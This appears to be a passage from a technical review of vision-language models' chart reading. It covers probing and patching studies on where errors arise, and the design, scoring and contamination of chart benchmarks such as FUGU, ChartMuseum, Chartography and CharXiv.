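Reading the chart more precisely would not have helped the models that extrapolated, because that curve has no value at a flow of 73. They either lacked the rule or failed to detect that it applied. Stating the rule in the question would help separate these explanations, because a model that lacked only the rule should then answer correctly, while one that failed to detect where the curve ends might still extrapolate.

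## Where in the model the errors arise

Suppose a model gives the wrong growth rate for product B, whose 2024 bar ends at 42. The error could have arisen in any of three ways, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. The vision encoder may not have recorded where the bar ends, in which case no later part of the model can recover it. The encoder may have recorded it, but the language model may have failed to extract it from the vectors that the adapter passes on. Or the language model may have extracted 42 correctly and then misused it, for example by dividing by the wrong number.

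Each failure needs a different remedy. If the encoder discards a height, training the language model to calculate cannot recover it. A better encoder cannot help when the language model already receives the right information but does not use it.

Sugiura et al. and Xie et al. sorted wrong answers by hand and could tell from a response that Gemini had misread a chart. But they could not tell whether the encoder had failed or the model had failed to extract what the encoder recorded, because both failures would produce the same misreading. Researchers have to examine the model's internal vectors to separate the two.

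### How probes and patching work

A linear probe tests whether vectors contain a particular fact. A researcher could draw a thousand versions of the A/B/C chart with different heights for B's 2024 bar, store the encoder's vectors for each, and train a classifier to predict the height from them. The classifier scores each possible height with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors and picks the height with the highest score. If it predicts the height correctly on new charts, the vectors contain the height in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

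A probe can fail even when the vectors contain the fact, because they may encode it in a form too complicated for the probe to read. It can also succeed when the language model doesn't use the fact, because the probe learns its own weights and may rely on numbers that don't affect the language model's output.

Probes can also rely on shortcuts. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on diagrams of coloured nodes joined by arrows. Some probes predicted the colour of a particular node almost perfectly, but only because they output whatever colour was in the patch, without identifying the node. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams that lacked the node and training the probes to recognise its absence.

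In one study, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right direction for an arrow 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet probes could recover the direction from the language model's internal vectors.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher takes two charts that differ in a single fact. For example, B's 2024 bar ends at 42 in the first chart and at 62 in the second. The researcher runs the model on both charts, then runs it on the second again while replacing some of its vectors with the corresponding ones from the first. If the answer changes from 62 to 42, those vectors carry the bar's height and the model relies on them.

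Niu and colleagues applied this method to the two small models that read simple bar charts with about 97% accuracy. They measured M, the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one, as a difference in log probability, and calculated how much of that preference the patch restored:

R = (M patched − M altered) / (M original − M altered)

If M is 6 on the original chart, −4 on the altered chart and 4 after the patch, R is 0.8. An R of 1 means the patch fully restored the original preference.

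In one experiment, researchers changed the height of a bar by one tick and patched the vectors that the adapter passes to the language model. Patching the area around the top of the bar gave an average R of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 for InternVL3.5-8B. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, although the body usually covered more of the image. The models therefore rely mainly on the top of the bar, as a person would.

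Both models could also combine a height from one chart with a scale from another. Suppose a bar reads 42 in the original chart. A second chart raises the bar by one tick, to 62, and a third keeps the original height but doubles the scale, so the bar reads 84. Patching in the height from the second chart and the scale from the third should give 124, which none of the three charts shows. In 500 such tests with four candidate answers, InternVL3.5-8B favoured the combined value 99.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 90.8%.

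Part of what the models take from the legend seems to reach the answer less directly, through the word in the question that names the series. Niu and colleagues swapped two legend entries, then restored the original legend vectors in an early layer of the language model. This almost fully restored the original preference. But when they also reset the vectors for the series name in the question to their swapped-legend values in a later layer, R fell from 0.97 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.91 to 0.70 for InternVL3.5-8B. Resetting the category name had almost no effect.

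Because these experiments used only charts that both models read correctly, they show how information moves through the models when they read a chart correctly, but not where it is lost when they misread one.

### FUGU and the handoff to the language model

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of failures with a test called FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding). It has 3,968 questions on 768 scatter plots, each with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. Every point on a plot has its own combination of colour and shape, and has whole-number coordinates on axes labelled from 0 to 8, so a reader never has to interpolate. The questions ask for the number of points, the coordinates of one point, the distance between two points, the point with the highest or lowest value on an axis, or the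 mean position of the points.

The main experiments covered three open models. InternVL3 14B answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and LLaMA-3.2 11B 55.0%. All three counted perfectly when there was one point and got every count wrong when there were 16.

Tartaglini and colleagues also asked the models to list the coordinates of every point. LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded ones, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from a peak of 60% to 20%. InternVL3's stayed close to perfect. When the researchers supplied the true coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially overall, while InternVL3 changed little because it had little room to improve.

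The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the mathematical reasoning after the reading is sound. Two of the five tasks require little reasoning once the model has a list of the true coordinates, because it can copy a point's position from the list and count the points by counting the entries. The other three tasks test reasoning better, and on one of them, finding the distance between two points, LLaMA-3.2 did not improve at all.

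The model's distance answers were typically within one unit of the truth, which suggests mistakes in squaring and taking square roots. The prompt may have made these mistakes more likely. The published example includes the true coordinates, followed by an instruction to respond only with the answer. If the distance questions had the same instruction, the model had to calculate without writing down the steps.

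To find out where the coordinates were lost, the researchers trained probes on each layer of the encoders and language models. In all three encoders, a probe could predict the position of every point with 100% accuracy on test plots, including combinations of coordinates absent from its training data. Probe accuracy was lower in the language models. It dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision, rose gradually in LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also best at listing coordinates. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore place the main fault in the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model.

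The encoder result is convincing for these plots, but they test only coarse position. LLaMA-3.2's encoder cuts the image into 40 × 40 patches, so neighbouring whole-number positions can be up to five patches apart. A probe can succeed by identifying which patches contain the red square, without locating the square within a patch. On the A/B/C chart, the difference between 42 and 44 is about a third of a patch, and FUGU cannot show whether an encoder preserves differences that small.

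The drop in the language models is harder to interpret. The encoder probes received the vectors for the whole image at once, about two million numbers per plot for LLaMA-3.2, while the language-model probes received only the vectors for the words in the prompt. The low accuracy of the language-model probes shows that the coordinates had not fully reached those word vectors in a simple form, but the coordinates may still have been available elsewhere in the language model.

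Yoshida and colleagues probed the image positions inside the language model. On their diagrams, probes recovered information almost as well just after the adapter as from the encoder's last layer, and their performance changed little in later layers. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports similar evidence from two small open models that failed to count how often two lines cross on a simple line chart. Probes solved the task with at least 99.47% accuracy both before and after the adapter. If this holds for other models, the adapter loses little information, and the difficulty lies in how the language model uses what it receives.

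Patching showed that the encoders spread information across image patches. In the earliest layer, swapping the patches that contained the points changed every answer, as expected, since this amounts to swapping the images. In deeper layers, swapping those patches had less effect, and swapping the whole layer had more effect than swapping either those patches or the rest of the image. The researchers suggest that this scattering makes it harder for a language model to extract the information.

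### Plots with many points, and the effect of fine-tuning

By contrast, supplying true coordinates lowered accuracy on a second set of plots with 16 to 128 points. The models had to judge whether a correlation was above 0.5, which of two clusters a point belonged to, which type of function fitted the data, or which point was an outlier. Accuracy fell on all four tasks and at every number of points. The models never listed coordinates unprompted.

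A plot of 128 points becomes a list of 256 numbers, and a curve is much harder to recognise in that list than in a picture. The result suggests that the models picked up useful information about the overall pattern from the image, even if they could not have reported each point. Wrong coordinates also cannot be the only cause of failure on these tasks, because the models did badly even with the correct ones.

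Tartaglini and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on up to 100,000 examples of all nine tasks. Average test accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.7% for LLaMA-3.2, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL3. The results by task vary more:

| Task | LLaMA-3.2 | LLaVA-OneVision | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 63.5 → 99.3 | 65.8 → 86.8 | 63.9 → 100.0 |
| Position | 63.9 → 91.7 | 41.9 → 88.0 | 91.5 → 99.2 |
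| Distance | 56.6 → 87.3 | 33.8 → 36.3 | 69.7 → 87.7 |
| Highest or lowest point | 50.8 → 68.1 | 66.3 → 65.2 | 80.5 → 88.5 |
| Mean | 43.5 → 50.5 | 52.5 → 94.2 | 22.0 → 93.3 |
| Correlation | 74.6 → 82.3 | 69.0 → 76.7 | 55.8 → 71.0 |
| Cluster | 74.8 → 90.4 | 82.9 → 93.8 | 91.5 → 92.5 |
| Function | 26.5 → 52.1 | 49.2 → 69.8 | 44.8 → 65.2 |
| Outlier | 34.5 → 86.8 | 48.5 → 87.0 | 67.5 → 87.2 |

The researchers suspect fundamental limits in the architecture because the models did not reach perfect scores. The table only weakly supports this, since a limit common to these architectures should affect the same tasks in each model. LLaVA-OneVision almost mastered questions about means but barely improved on distance, while LLaMA-3.2 did well on distance but still failed half the questions about means. All three models also reached 98% to 99% accuracy on their training examples, so they may have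 needed more varied examples to generalise.

The near-perfect counts also call for caution, because the plots contain only five possible numbers of points. A fine-tuned model may have learned to tell five levels of crowding apart instead of counting the points.

### The case that the encoder is a limit

Seven months before FUGU, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* that the vision encoder "remains a critical bottleneck". They studied one version of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images with captions.

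They first tested CLIP without a language model. It had to pick the correct caption for a chart from a set that included plausible wrong ones, such as a caption giving 40.6% where the chart showed 76.3%. It scored 25.5% on average, barely above the 21.3% expected from guessing. They then trained it further on about 8 million captions, mostly about charts. This raised the score to 41.5%, or to 51.4% when the training included deliberately wrong captions.

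Next, they built vision-language models around each version of the encoder, with language models of 13 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. The chart-specific stage of training used 250,000 examples. The table shows how the encoders compare:

| Encoder | Correct caption | 13B model, benchmark average | 3.8B model, benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.5 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Trained on charts | 41.5 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
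| Trained on charts with wrong captions | 51.4 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Doubling the encoder's score on captions raised benchmark scores by only 2.6 to 5.0 points. Training the language model to use the encoder's output helped much more. The 13B model scored 25.9% before the chart-specific stage and 53.2% after it, even with the encoder's weights fixed. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, its score rose from 51.2% to 78.4%, even though the encoder could only guess at the captions for the same charts.

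The original CLIP therefore encoded much more information about charts than the caption test revealed. Liu and colleagues agree, and note that the caption test, like a linear probe, detects only information in a simple form. As a control, they started from an encoder with random weights, and the chart-specific training failed, so the language model's success depended on what CLIP had encoded.

Their evidence for an encoder limit is that the improved encoders kept their lead as chart-specific training increased. But in separate runs with up to 800,000 examples from a single data set, the lead started at 4 to 6 points and shrank to about 1 point on PlotQA and the easier part of DVQA, and to 4 points on the harder part. More training of the language model therefore nearly closed the gap on two of the three tests, which it could not have done if the original encoder had discarded essential information.

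The comparison also favors the improved encoders, because their extra training included charts from the same data sets as the benchmarks. With the 13B model, the gains were largest on FigureQA and DVQA, at 6 to 7 points, while both ChartBench scores fell slightly.

### How the two studies can disagree

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different charts and measured different things. FUGU's main tasks use plots with at most 16 large coloured points. DVQA and PlotQA charts have legends, titles and many values, and Liu and colleagues' encoder received them at only 336 × 336 pixels. An encoder that preserves the position of a red square may still blur a tick label or the end of a thin bar.

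FUGU's probes show that information is present, but not how much training a language model would need to use it. Liu and colleagues instead measured how well a language model did on benchmarks with each encoder after a certain amount of training. By that measure, an encoder can be a bottleneck even if it discards nothing, because it may store information in a form that the language model needs more training to use. They explain part of the improved encoder's benefit this way, and the shrinking gap fits that explanation.

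The encoder can matter more when the component that reads its output is simpler. *Bar-JEPA* (2026) describes a system without a language model that extracts values from bar charts. The system recovered no values from real charts when its encoder had not been trained on charts, but after further training of the encoder on charts, 42% of its values were within 5% of the truth. The encoder's vectors may have contained the bar heights even before that training, but the component that read them could not extract any.

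Some claims about encoders rest on weaker evidence. The survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) calls the encoder's loss of fine spatial detail a primary bottleneck. One of its examples is a model that copies the label "Revenue: $5M" but cannot tell whether the bar is the tallest. The same error could equally occur if the encoder recorded the bar's height but the language model failed to extract it.

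For small open models on simple charts, the evidence suggests that errors arise mainly during extraction. Their encoders may also lose the detail needed for dense charts or precise readings, but neither study tested for this.

### ChartProbe and training on simple skills

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *ChartProbe*, studied models' answers rather than their vectors. They trained models on one simple skill and checked whether their answers to complex questions improved. They argue that if multi-step reasoning were the main limit, only training in reasoning should help, but if an earlier skill were the limit, training that skill should help too.

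Their "probes" are questions, not classifiers. A program fills in 26 question templates using the code and data behind each chart, so every reference answer is exact:

| Skill | Templates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | How many bars are there? Is the tallest more than twice the height of the shortest? |
| Grounding | 9 | What is the name of the tallest bar? What is the value for a named bar? |
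| Simple reasoning | 9 | What is the total? Which two categories are closest in value? |

Perception here means comparing marks by eye, without reading values. Grounding covers both matching and reading values, so the study cannot separate these two steps.

The training set came from 1,000 bar charts with a single series, and contained no complex questions or worked solutions. Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each skill separately and on two combinations. They then tested them on 500 complex questions about other bar charts and 500 about pie charts, a type absent from the training. The scores measure how similar each answer's text is to the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

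| Training | InternVL3.5-8B, bar / pie | Qwen3.5-9B, bar / pie | LLaVA-1.6, bar / pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.6 / 9.0 | 17.3 / 18.5 |
| Perception | 36.7 / 40.9 | 17.6 / 25.8 | 22.2 / 20.4 |
| Grounding | 36.5 / 39.4 | 13.3 / 18.1 | 19.4 / 17.4 |
| Simple reasoning | 36.6 / 39.5 | 23.2 / 28.8 | 25.9 / 20.4 |
| Perception and grounding | 28.5 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 36.6 | 18.9 / 17.4 |
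| All three | 35.6 / 40.6 | 24.7 / 32.3 | 26.2 / 24.2 |

Almost every kind of training raised the scores. Scores also rose on ChartQA, whose charts and questions come from a different source. On ChartQA's bar charts, perception training alone raised InternVL3.5-8B's score from 76.9 to 83.7 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 39.7 to 71.7. Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that many apparent failures of complex reasoning come from the simpler skills it depends on, and they report similar gains on images that are not charts.

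The scoring makes this conclusion uncertain. If the reference answer is "B, 33.3%", the wrong answer "C, 33.3%" scores about 88 because it shares seven of its eight characters with the reference. The correct answer "B grew the fastest, by 33.3%" scores about 44 because most of its characters are absent from the reference. A model can therefore raise its score a lot by learning to answer briefly, and all the training questions had brief answers.

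In several of the paper's examples, the untrained model had the right content but gave it in a long explanation or ran out of space before finishing. Khoshnoodi and Bargal describe some of the improvements as format repairs.

The scores on the simple questions suggest that the problem was widespread. Before training, LLaVA-1.6 answered 0.3% of the perception questions about bar charts correctly, which the paper interprets as an inability to read the charts. But some of those questions require only a yes or a no, so blind guessing would score far higher than 0.3%. Most of the model's answers must have been in a form that the scoring did not accept.

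Training InternVL3.5-8B on perception, grounding or simple reasoning raised its score on complex bar-chart questions by almost the same amount in each case, 12.5 to 12.7 points. But grounding training cut its accuracy on the simple-reasoning questions from 53.5% to 35.6%, while simple-reasoning training raised it to 68.4%. Because the three kinds of training affected its skills so differently, the nearly equal gains are more likely to come from something they had in common, such as the short answers.

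This explanation fits Qwen3.5-9B less well. Its scores on bar charts ranged from 13.3 to 28.1 depending on the training. Some of that difference may reflect better chart reading, but the training may also have corrected the model's answer format to different degrees. Training control models to give short answers to questions unrelated to charts would help separate the two effects.

The amount of training data also mattered. Khoshnoodi and Bargal retrained InternVL3.5-8B on the two skill combinations, using only as many examples as they had used for single skills. Training on perception and grounding together worked slightly better than before, but the gain on pie charts from training on all three skills shrank from 14.6 points to 2.1.

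The encoder's weights stayed fixed throughout, so any real improvement in reading must have come from better use of information the encoder already recorded. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that a language model can learn to extract much more from an unchanged encoder. The study never tried to improve the encoder, so it does not show that the encoder was good enough. A gain from perception training also does not rule out a weakness in reasoning, since a model can be weak at both.

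### What is known about frontier models

None of these probing and patching experiments covers a frontier model. Both methods require access to a model's internal vectors, which outside researchers do not have for commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. For these models, the evidence consists of their answers and how those answers change when researchers change the input.

On FUGU, commercial models from 2025 no longer had the problem the study set out to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.5% on counting and 99.6% on position, and GPT-5 scored 99.2% and 100%. They were weaker on plots with many points, where GPT-5 scored 82.9% on correlations and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.0% on types of function. GPT-5 also scored only 19.7% on the mean position, even though it located every point it was asked about. The limit of 1,000 tokens per response may have cut its calculation short.

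Guo and colleagues came closest to separating reading from reasoning in a commercial model. Besides the two conditions described earlier, in which GPT-4o reasoned step by step, they made this 2024 model answer the same 60 CharXiv questions immediately:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 43.3% |
| Reason step by step first | 53.3% |
| Receive the relevant visual information in writing, answer immediately | 61.7% |
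| Receive the information and reason step by step | 86.7% |

Reasoning alone added 10 points and the visual information alone added 18, but together they added 43. GPT-4o therefore had weaknesses in both, and each weakness limited the gain from fixing the other, so an experiment that fixes only one will underestimate how much it matters. Because the visual information was supplied in writing, it bypassed both the encoder and the extraction step, so the test cannot separate encoder errors from extraction errors.

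For newer models, the balance between perception and reasoning errors depends heavily on the questions. Xie and colleagues attributed 47.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on data videos to perception and 42.5% to reasoning. In Sugiura and colleagues' sample from Gemini 3 Pro, perception errors far outnumbered reasoning errors. Questions about the videos often required the model to judge whether a fact supported a claim, which gave it more chances to make reasoning errors.

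In the contour-plot experiment of November 2026, giving GPT-6.1 Sol a magnified crop removed nearly all of its errors on the plots with misleading labels. The question and the required comparison stayed the same, so most of the errors must have arisen in finding and matching the labels, not in reasoning about them. It is unknown whether the encoder blurred the crowded lines or the language model attached the wrong label to them.

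The division into three sites may also fit future models less well. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, note that the developers of Kimi K3 trained its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and that other recent models have no encoder at all. In their experiments, small models without an encoder did worse on questions about images than small models with one, even with the same total training computation. The gap was largest on tests of reading text and charts, and enlarging the language model by the number of parameters in the missing encoder did not close it.

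Performance recovered when the researchers put image-only parameters in the first layers of the language model. Such a model still needs parameters dedicated to vision, but it has no separate encoder, so information can't be lost between an encoder and the language model. To find where the model misread a bar, researchers would have to trace the error through its layers one by one.

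## Choosing a benchmark and interpreting its score

In July 2026, the best vision-language models scored 93% on one widely used chart benchmark and 45% on another. To interpret these scores, it helps to know what kind of reading each benchmark requires, how its graders decide whether an answer is correct, and whether a model could have found the answers without reading the charts.

### From computer-drawn charts to professional ones

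FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA date from 2017 to 2020 and use computer-drawn charts with questions generated from templates, so the reference answers are exact and the data sets can be very large. Researchers can use them to test one operation at a time, such as finding a value, comparing two bars or adding several. PlotQA is still useful for testing value reading, because its plots apparently have no printed values. But computer-drawn charts lack the irregularities of published ones, and the answers to FigureQA's yes-or-no questions are easy to guess.

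ChartQA (2022) uses real bar, line and pie charts from four sources, including Statista and the Pew Research Center. People wrote some of its questions and a program generated the rest. *CHARTQAPRO* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 90.5% on ChartQA.

A high score on ChartQA is mostly evidence that a model can read text. Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out all the text on each chart, without seeing the question or estimating unprinted values. Given this text in place of the chart, the model answered 74.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.4% when it saw the image. On their own benchmark, ChartMuseum, it answered 15.2% correctly from the text, compared with 61.3% from the image.

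ChartQAPro is a broader test than ChartQA, with 1,341 charts, including dashboards and infographics, from 99 sources. Some of its 1,948 questions are hypothetical, some continue a conversation, and some have no answer in the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.8% and people scored 85.0%. The variety makes ChartQAPro a reasonable test for a general assistant, but the overall score mixes so many skills that it is a poor measure of any one of them.

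For ChartMuseum, 13 computer scientists wrote 1,162 questions without help from language models and sorted them into four types. The table covers the 1,000 test questions and the best model at release, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Question type | How a reader finds the answer | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Almost entirely from text on the chart | 123 | 87.8% |
| Text or visual | From either text or marks | 234 | 70.1% |
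| Synthesis | From text and marks together | 133 | 64.7% |
| Visual | Most easily from the marks | 510 | 53.3% |

People scored 93.0% on a sample of 100 questions and got 56 of the 57 visual ones right. These scores are based on the majority answer among three people, so a single reader would probably score somewhat lower.

Every ChartMuseum question has one exact answer, with no margin for estimates. Tang and colleagues therefore asked for a value only where a mark lines up with a labelled tick. This makes a high score weak evidence that a model can read values between ticks, such as 42 from a bar that ends between the ticks for 40 and 60.

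Chartography requires more of that kind of estimation. Clinicians, engineers, scientists and finance professionals each chose or drew a chart from their own field and wrote a question of the kind they answer at work. They also listed every reading and calculation that leads to the answer, and three other experts checked each task. The model sees only the chart and the question, and cannot use tools such as image cropping or code execution.

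The next table compares scores at release with later ones. The July 2026 figures come from Garre and colleagues.

| Benchmark | People | Leading model at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv (2024) | About 90% | About 77%, GPT-4o | 96.4%, Claude Opus 5.5, late 2026 |
| ChartQAPro (2025) | 85.0% | 55.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72%, July 2026 |
| ChartMuseum (2025) | 93.0% | 63.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86%, July 2026 |
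| Chartography (2026) | – | 45.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6%, Gemini 4 Argon, November 2026 |

The approximate CharXiv figures combine the scores given earlier, with four descriptive questions for every reasoning question, so a high figure can hide weaker reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 could have reached its 96.4% with as little as 82% on the reasoning questions if it answered every descriptive question correctly.

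Old leaderboards can understate the best current scores. The public ChartMuseum leaderboard still ranks GPT-5-mini first at 63.3%, 23 points below the July 2026 figure. The July figures for ChartQAPro and ChartMuseum are probably out of date too, since the models that did much better on Chartography came later.

### Which answers count as correct

Exact matching is too strict for a bar without a printed value, because even a careful person can't tell 36 from 36.2 on the A/B/C chart. ChartQA therefore uses relaxed accuracy, which accepts a number within 5% of the reference answer.

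The 5% margin is far too loose for answers that are years. Five percent of 2020 is 101, so if sales peaked in 2020, a model can answer 1919 and be marked correct. ChartQAPro (Masry et al.) fixes this by requiring an exact match for years, while keeping the 5% margin for other numbers.

The margin also does not depend on the axis range. Suppose a chart shows an index on an axis from 1,000 to 1,100. If the correct value is 1,050, relaxed accuracy accepts anything from 997.5 to 1,102.5, which covers the whole axis. On any chart, if the correct value is zero, relaxed accuracy accepts only zero.

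In Chartography, the expert who wrote each question sets the accepted range by judging how precisely a professional could read that chart. One map of wind speeds can only be read coarsely, so for an answer of 150 miles per hour the accepted range is 140 to 150. The growth chart described earlier has fine gridlines, so its accepted range is only 1 cm wide. Relaxed accuracy would accept 96 to 106 cm, so a model that followed a neighbouring percentile curve would pass.

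Of the 100 reference answers, 51 have at least one such range, 25 are exact numbers, and 24 are categories, sets or rankings. A model gets no credit for a partly correct answer, so the typical wrong answer on the wind rose scores zero even though two of its three directions are right. All-or-nothing scoring suits a professional who needs the complete answer, but it makes the score a poor measure of how many individual readings were correct.

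Most recent benchmarks use a model to judge responses, because a program that compares text would reject "seven" when the reference answer is "7". Chartography's judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the chart, so it cannot replace the expert's reading with its own.

Model judges are fairly reliable at this task. Sugiura and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 95% of the answers they checked. In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, a study of altered charts (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), three model judges graded the same 25,560 answers, and each pair agreed about 98% of the time. Errors of this size hardly matter when comparing models that are 25 points apart, but they could determine the ranking of models that all score around 95%.

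Chartography reports the mean pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. If a model makes T attempts at each of N tasks, and r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, then

score = 100/(N × T) × Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ

where i runs over the tasks and t over the attempts. With 100 tasks and 20 attempts at each, 45.0% means 900 correct attempts out of 2,000.

The mean score doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that always solves the same 45 of 100 tasks scores 45%, and so does a model that solves every task 45% of the time. Retrying can help only with the second model. Pass@1 is much stricter than counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt scores 20% by pass@1, but would succeed at least once in 20 attempts almost 99% of the time.

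Garre and colleagues report a margin of 1.1 points either way for the 45.0% score. This is so narrow that it seems to cover only how much the score would vary if the model attempted the same 100 tasks again. For a new set of 100 tasks of the same kind, the margin could be almost 10 points.

### The rise on Chartography

The table compares each developer's best score in July 2026 with its best on the leaderboard that Garre and colleagues maintained in November:

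| Developer | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 35.9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.6%, Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI | 45.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | 34.8%, Claude Fable 5 | 66.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Meta | 24.4%, Muse Spark 1.1 | 32.1%, Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Alibaba | 15.9%, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 29.1%, Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Moonshot AI | 12.6%, Kimi K2.5 | 26.6%, Kimi K3 |
| xAI | 17.3%, Grok 4.5 | 20.5%, Grok 4.6 |

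Three companies' scores rose by 26 to 36 points in about four months, while the others' rose by 3 to 14. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra is too small to show which model is better.

The screening kept only tasks that at least one frontier model had failed, so these scores do not estimate how often a model fails on professional charts in general. Suppose experts had written 300 tasks and the screening had removed 200 that every model solved. A model that scored 45% on the remaining 100 would have solved about 82% of the original 300.

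The tasks stayed the same, so the selection alone cannot have raised the scores. It may have favoured later models, because the screening targeted the weaknesses of the models available at the time. However, being newer than the screening was not enough for a high score. Claude Opus 5, which joined the leaderboard after the launch, scored only 27.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3%.

Training on the benchmark is harder to rule out. Surge AI publicly released the tasks, images and reference answers in July, so later training data may contain them. Other companies had access to the same files and their models gained less, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because companies filter their training data differently, and some models may have seen the answers while others did not. Testing the models on new tasks from the same experts would be a much better check.

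### New questions for CharXiv

Such a check exists for CharXiv. A held-out version of a benchmark consists of new, unpublished questions that resemble the public ones, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data sets, has extended CharXiv with 150 new tasks. The table adds results for newer models from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*:

| Model | Public CharXiv | New tasks | Difference |
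|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.3% | 87.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.0% | 85.1% | 10.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8% | 85.1% | 10.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.1% | 82.9% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% | 10.7 |

The lower scores must cover only the new tasks, because GPT-5.5 would have scored 91.8% on the new and public questions together even if it had failed all 150 new ones. With only 150 tasks, each of these scores has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the table isn't enough to tell which model is best on new charts. But every model's drop from its score on the public questions is too large to be due to chance.

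The models may have memorised public answers, or the new tasks may be harder. Mercor describes the new tasks as expert-built but does not explain how the experts wrote them or whether they match the public questions in difficulty.

A different mix of questions could explain the drop. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the public test has 5,000 questions, the same number as CharXiv's validation set, so four in five are descriptive. A model that answers 97% of the descriptive questions and 85% of the reasoning questions correctly would score 94.6% overall, which is GPT-5.5's public score. If all the new tasks were reasoning questions of the same difficulty, that model's score would drop to 85% even if it had memorised nothing.

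Mercor's other extensions show that its new tasks can differ greatly in difficulty from the public ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced academic knowledge, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9% on the public questions and 70.7% on Mercor's. Memorising public answers could only have raised the public score, so Mercor's questions must have been easier.

The differences in the CharXiv table are also fairly similar, at 8 to 12 points for models from three developers. Harder questions would produce that pattern. Memorisation could too, but only if all three developers' models had memorised about the same amount. The evidence leans towards harder questions but is not conclusive. Testing people on both sets would help, because training data could not explain a similar drop in their scores.

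### The same question with different data

Jiang and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by keeping the question and changing the chart. A vision-language model wrote code to redraw each chart, compared the result with the original and revised the code up to five times. People reviewed the difficult cases. The code then produced ten versions of each chart with new data, and a program calculated the new answers. The test used 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum. The table gives the average accuracy of nine commercial models, the newest of them from the GPT-5.4 generation:

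| Source of the questions | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |

A model that had memorised the answers to CharXiv should do worse once the data change. On average, the models did slightly better on the charts redrawn with new data than on the originals. GPT-5.4 rose from 77.0% to 80.3%, although its score fell by almost 11 points on Mercor's new tasks. For that model at least, harder questions are therefore a more likely explanation for Mercor's result than memorisation. The redrawn charts were also cleaner than the originals, which may have helped, but GPT-5.4 scored only 75.7% on redrawn charts that kept the original data.

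On ChartMuseum, models were about as accurate on redrawn charts as on the originals when the data stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 12 points when the data changed. Jiang and colleagues found that when commercial models had answered the original correctly, they answered 57.9% of the new versions correctly, repeated their old answer in 9.4% of cases and gave a different wrong answer in 32.7%. A model that had memorised an answer should repeat it, so memorised answers can account for only a small part of the failures.

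Some of the repeated answers may come from memorisation. One chart shows the ages at which people do various activities, and the question is which "time waster" lasts longest. The answer is watching television in the original chart but not in one altered version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose it for the altered version, and its reasoning described the original chart better than the altered one. Jiang and colleagues say this is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it, since the two charts looked similar and the bands had no marked endpoints.

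New data can also make a question harder. In another example, the model must name the month when a line peaks. The original chart labels that month on the axis, but in the altered version the peak falls on an unlabeled month, and only GPT-5.4, of the models shown, worked it out. People wrote the ChartMuseum questions for charts on which the answer was clear, but it may not be clear when the data are randomly generated.

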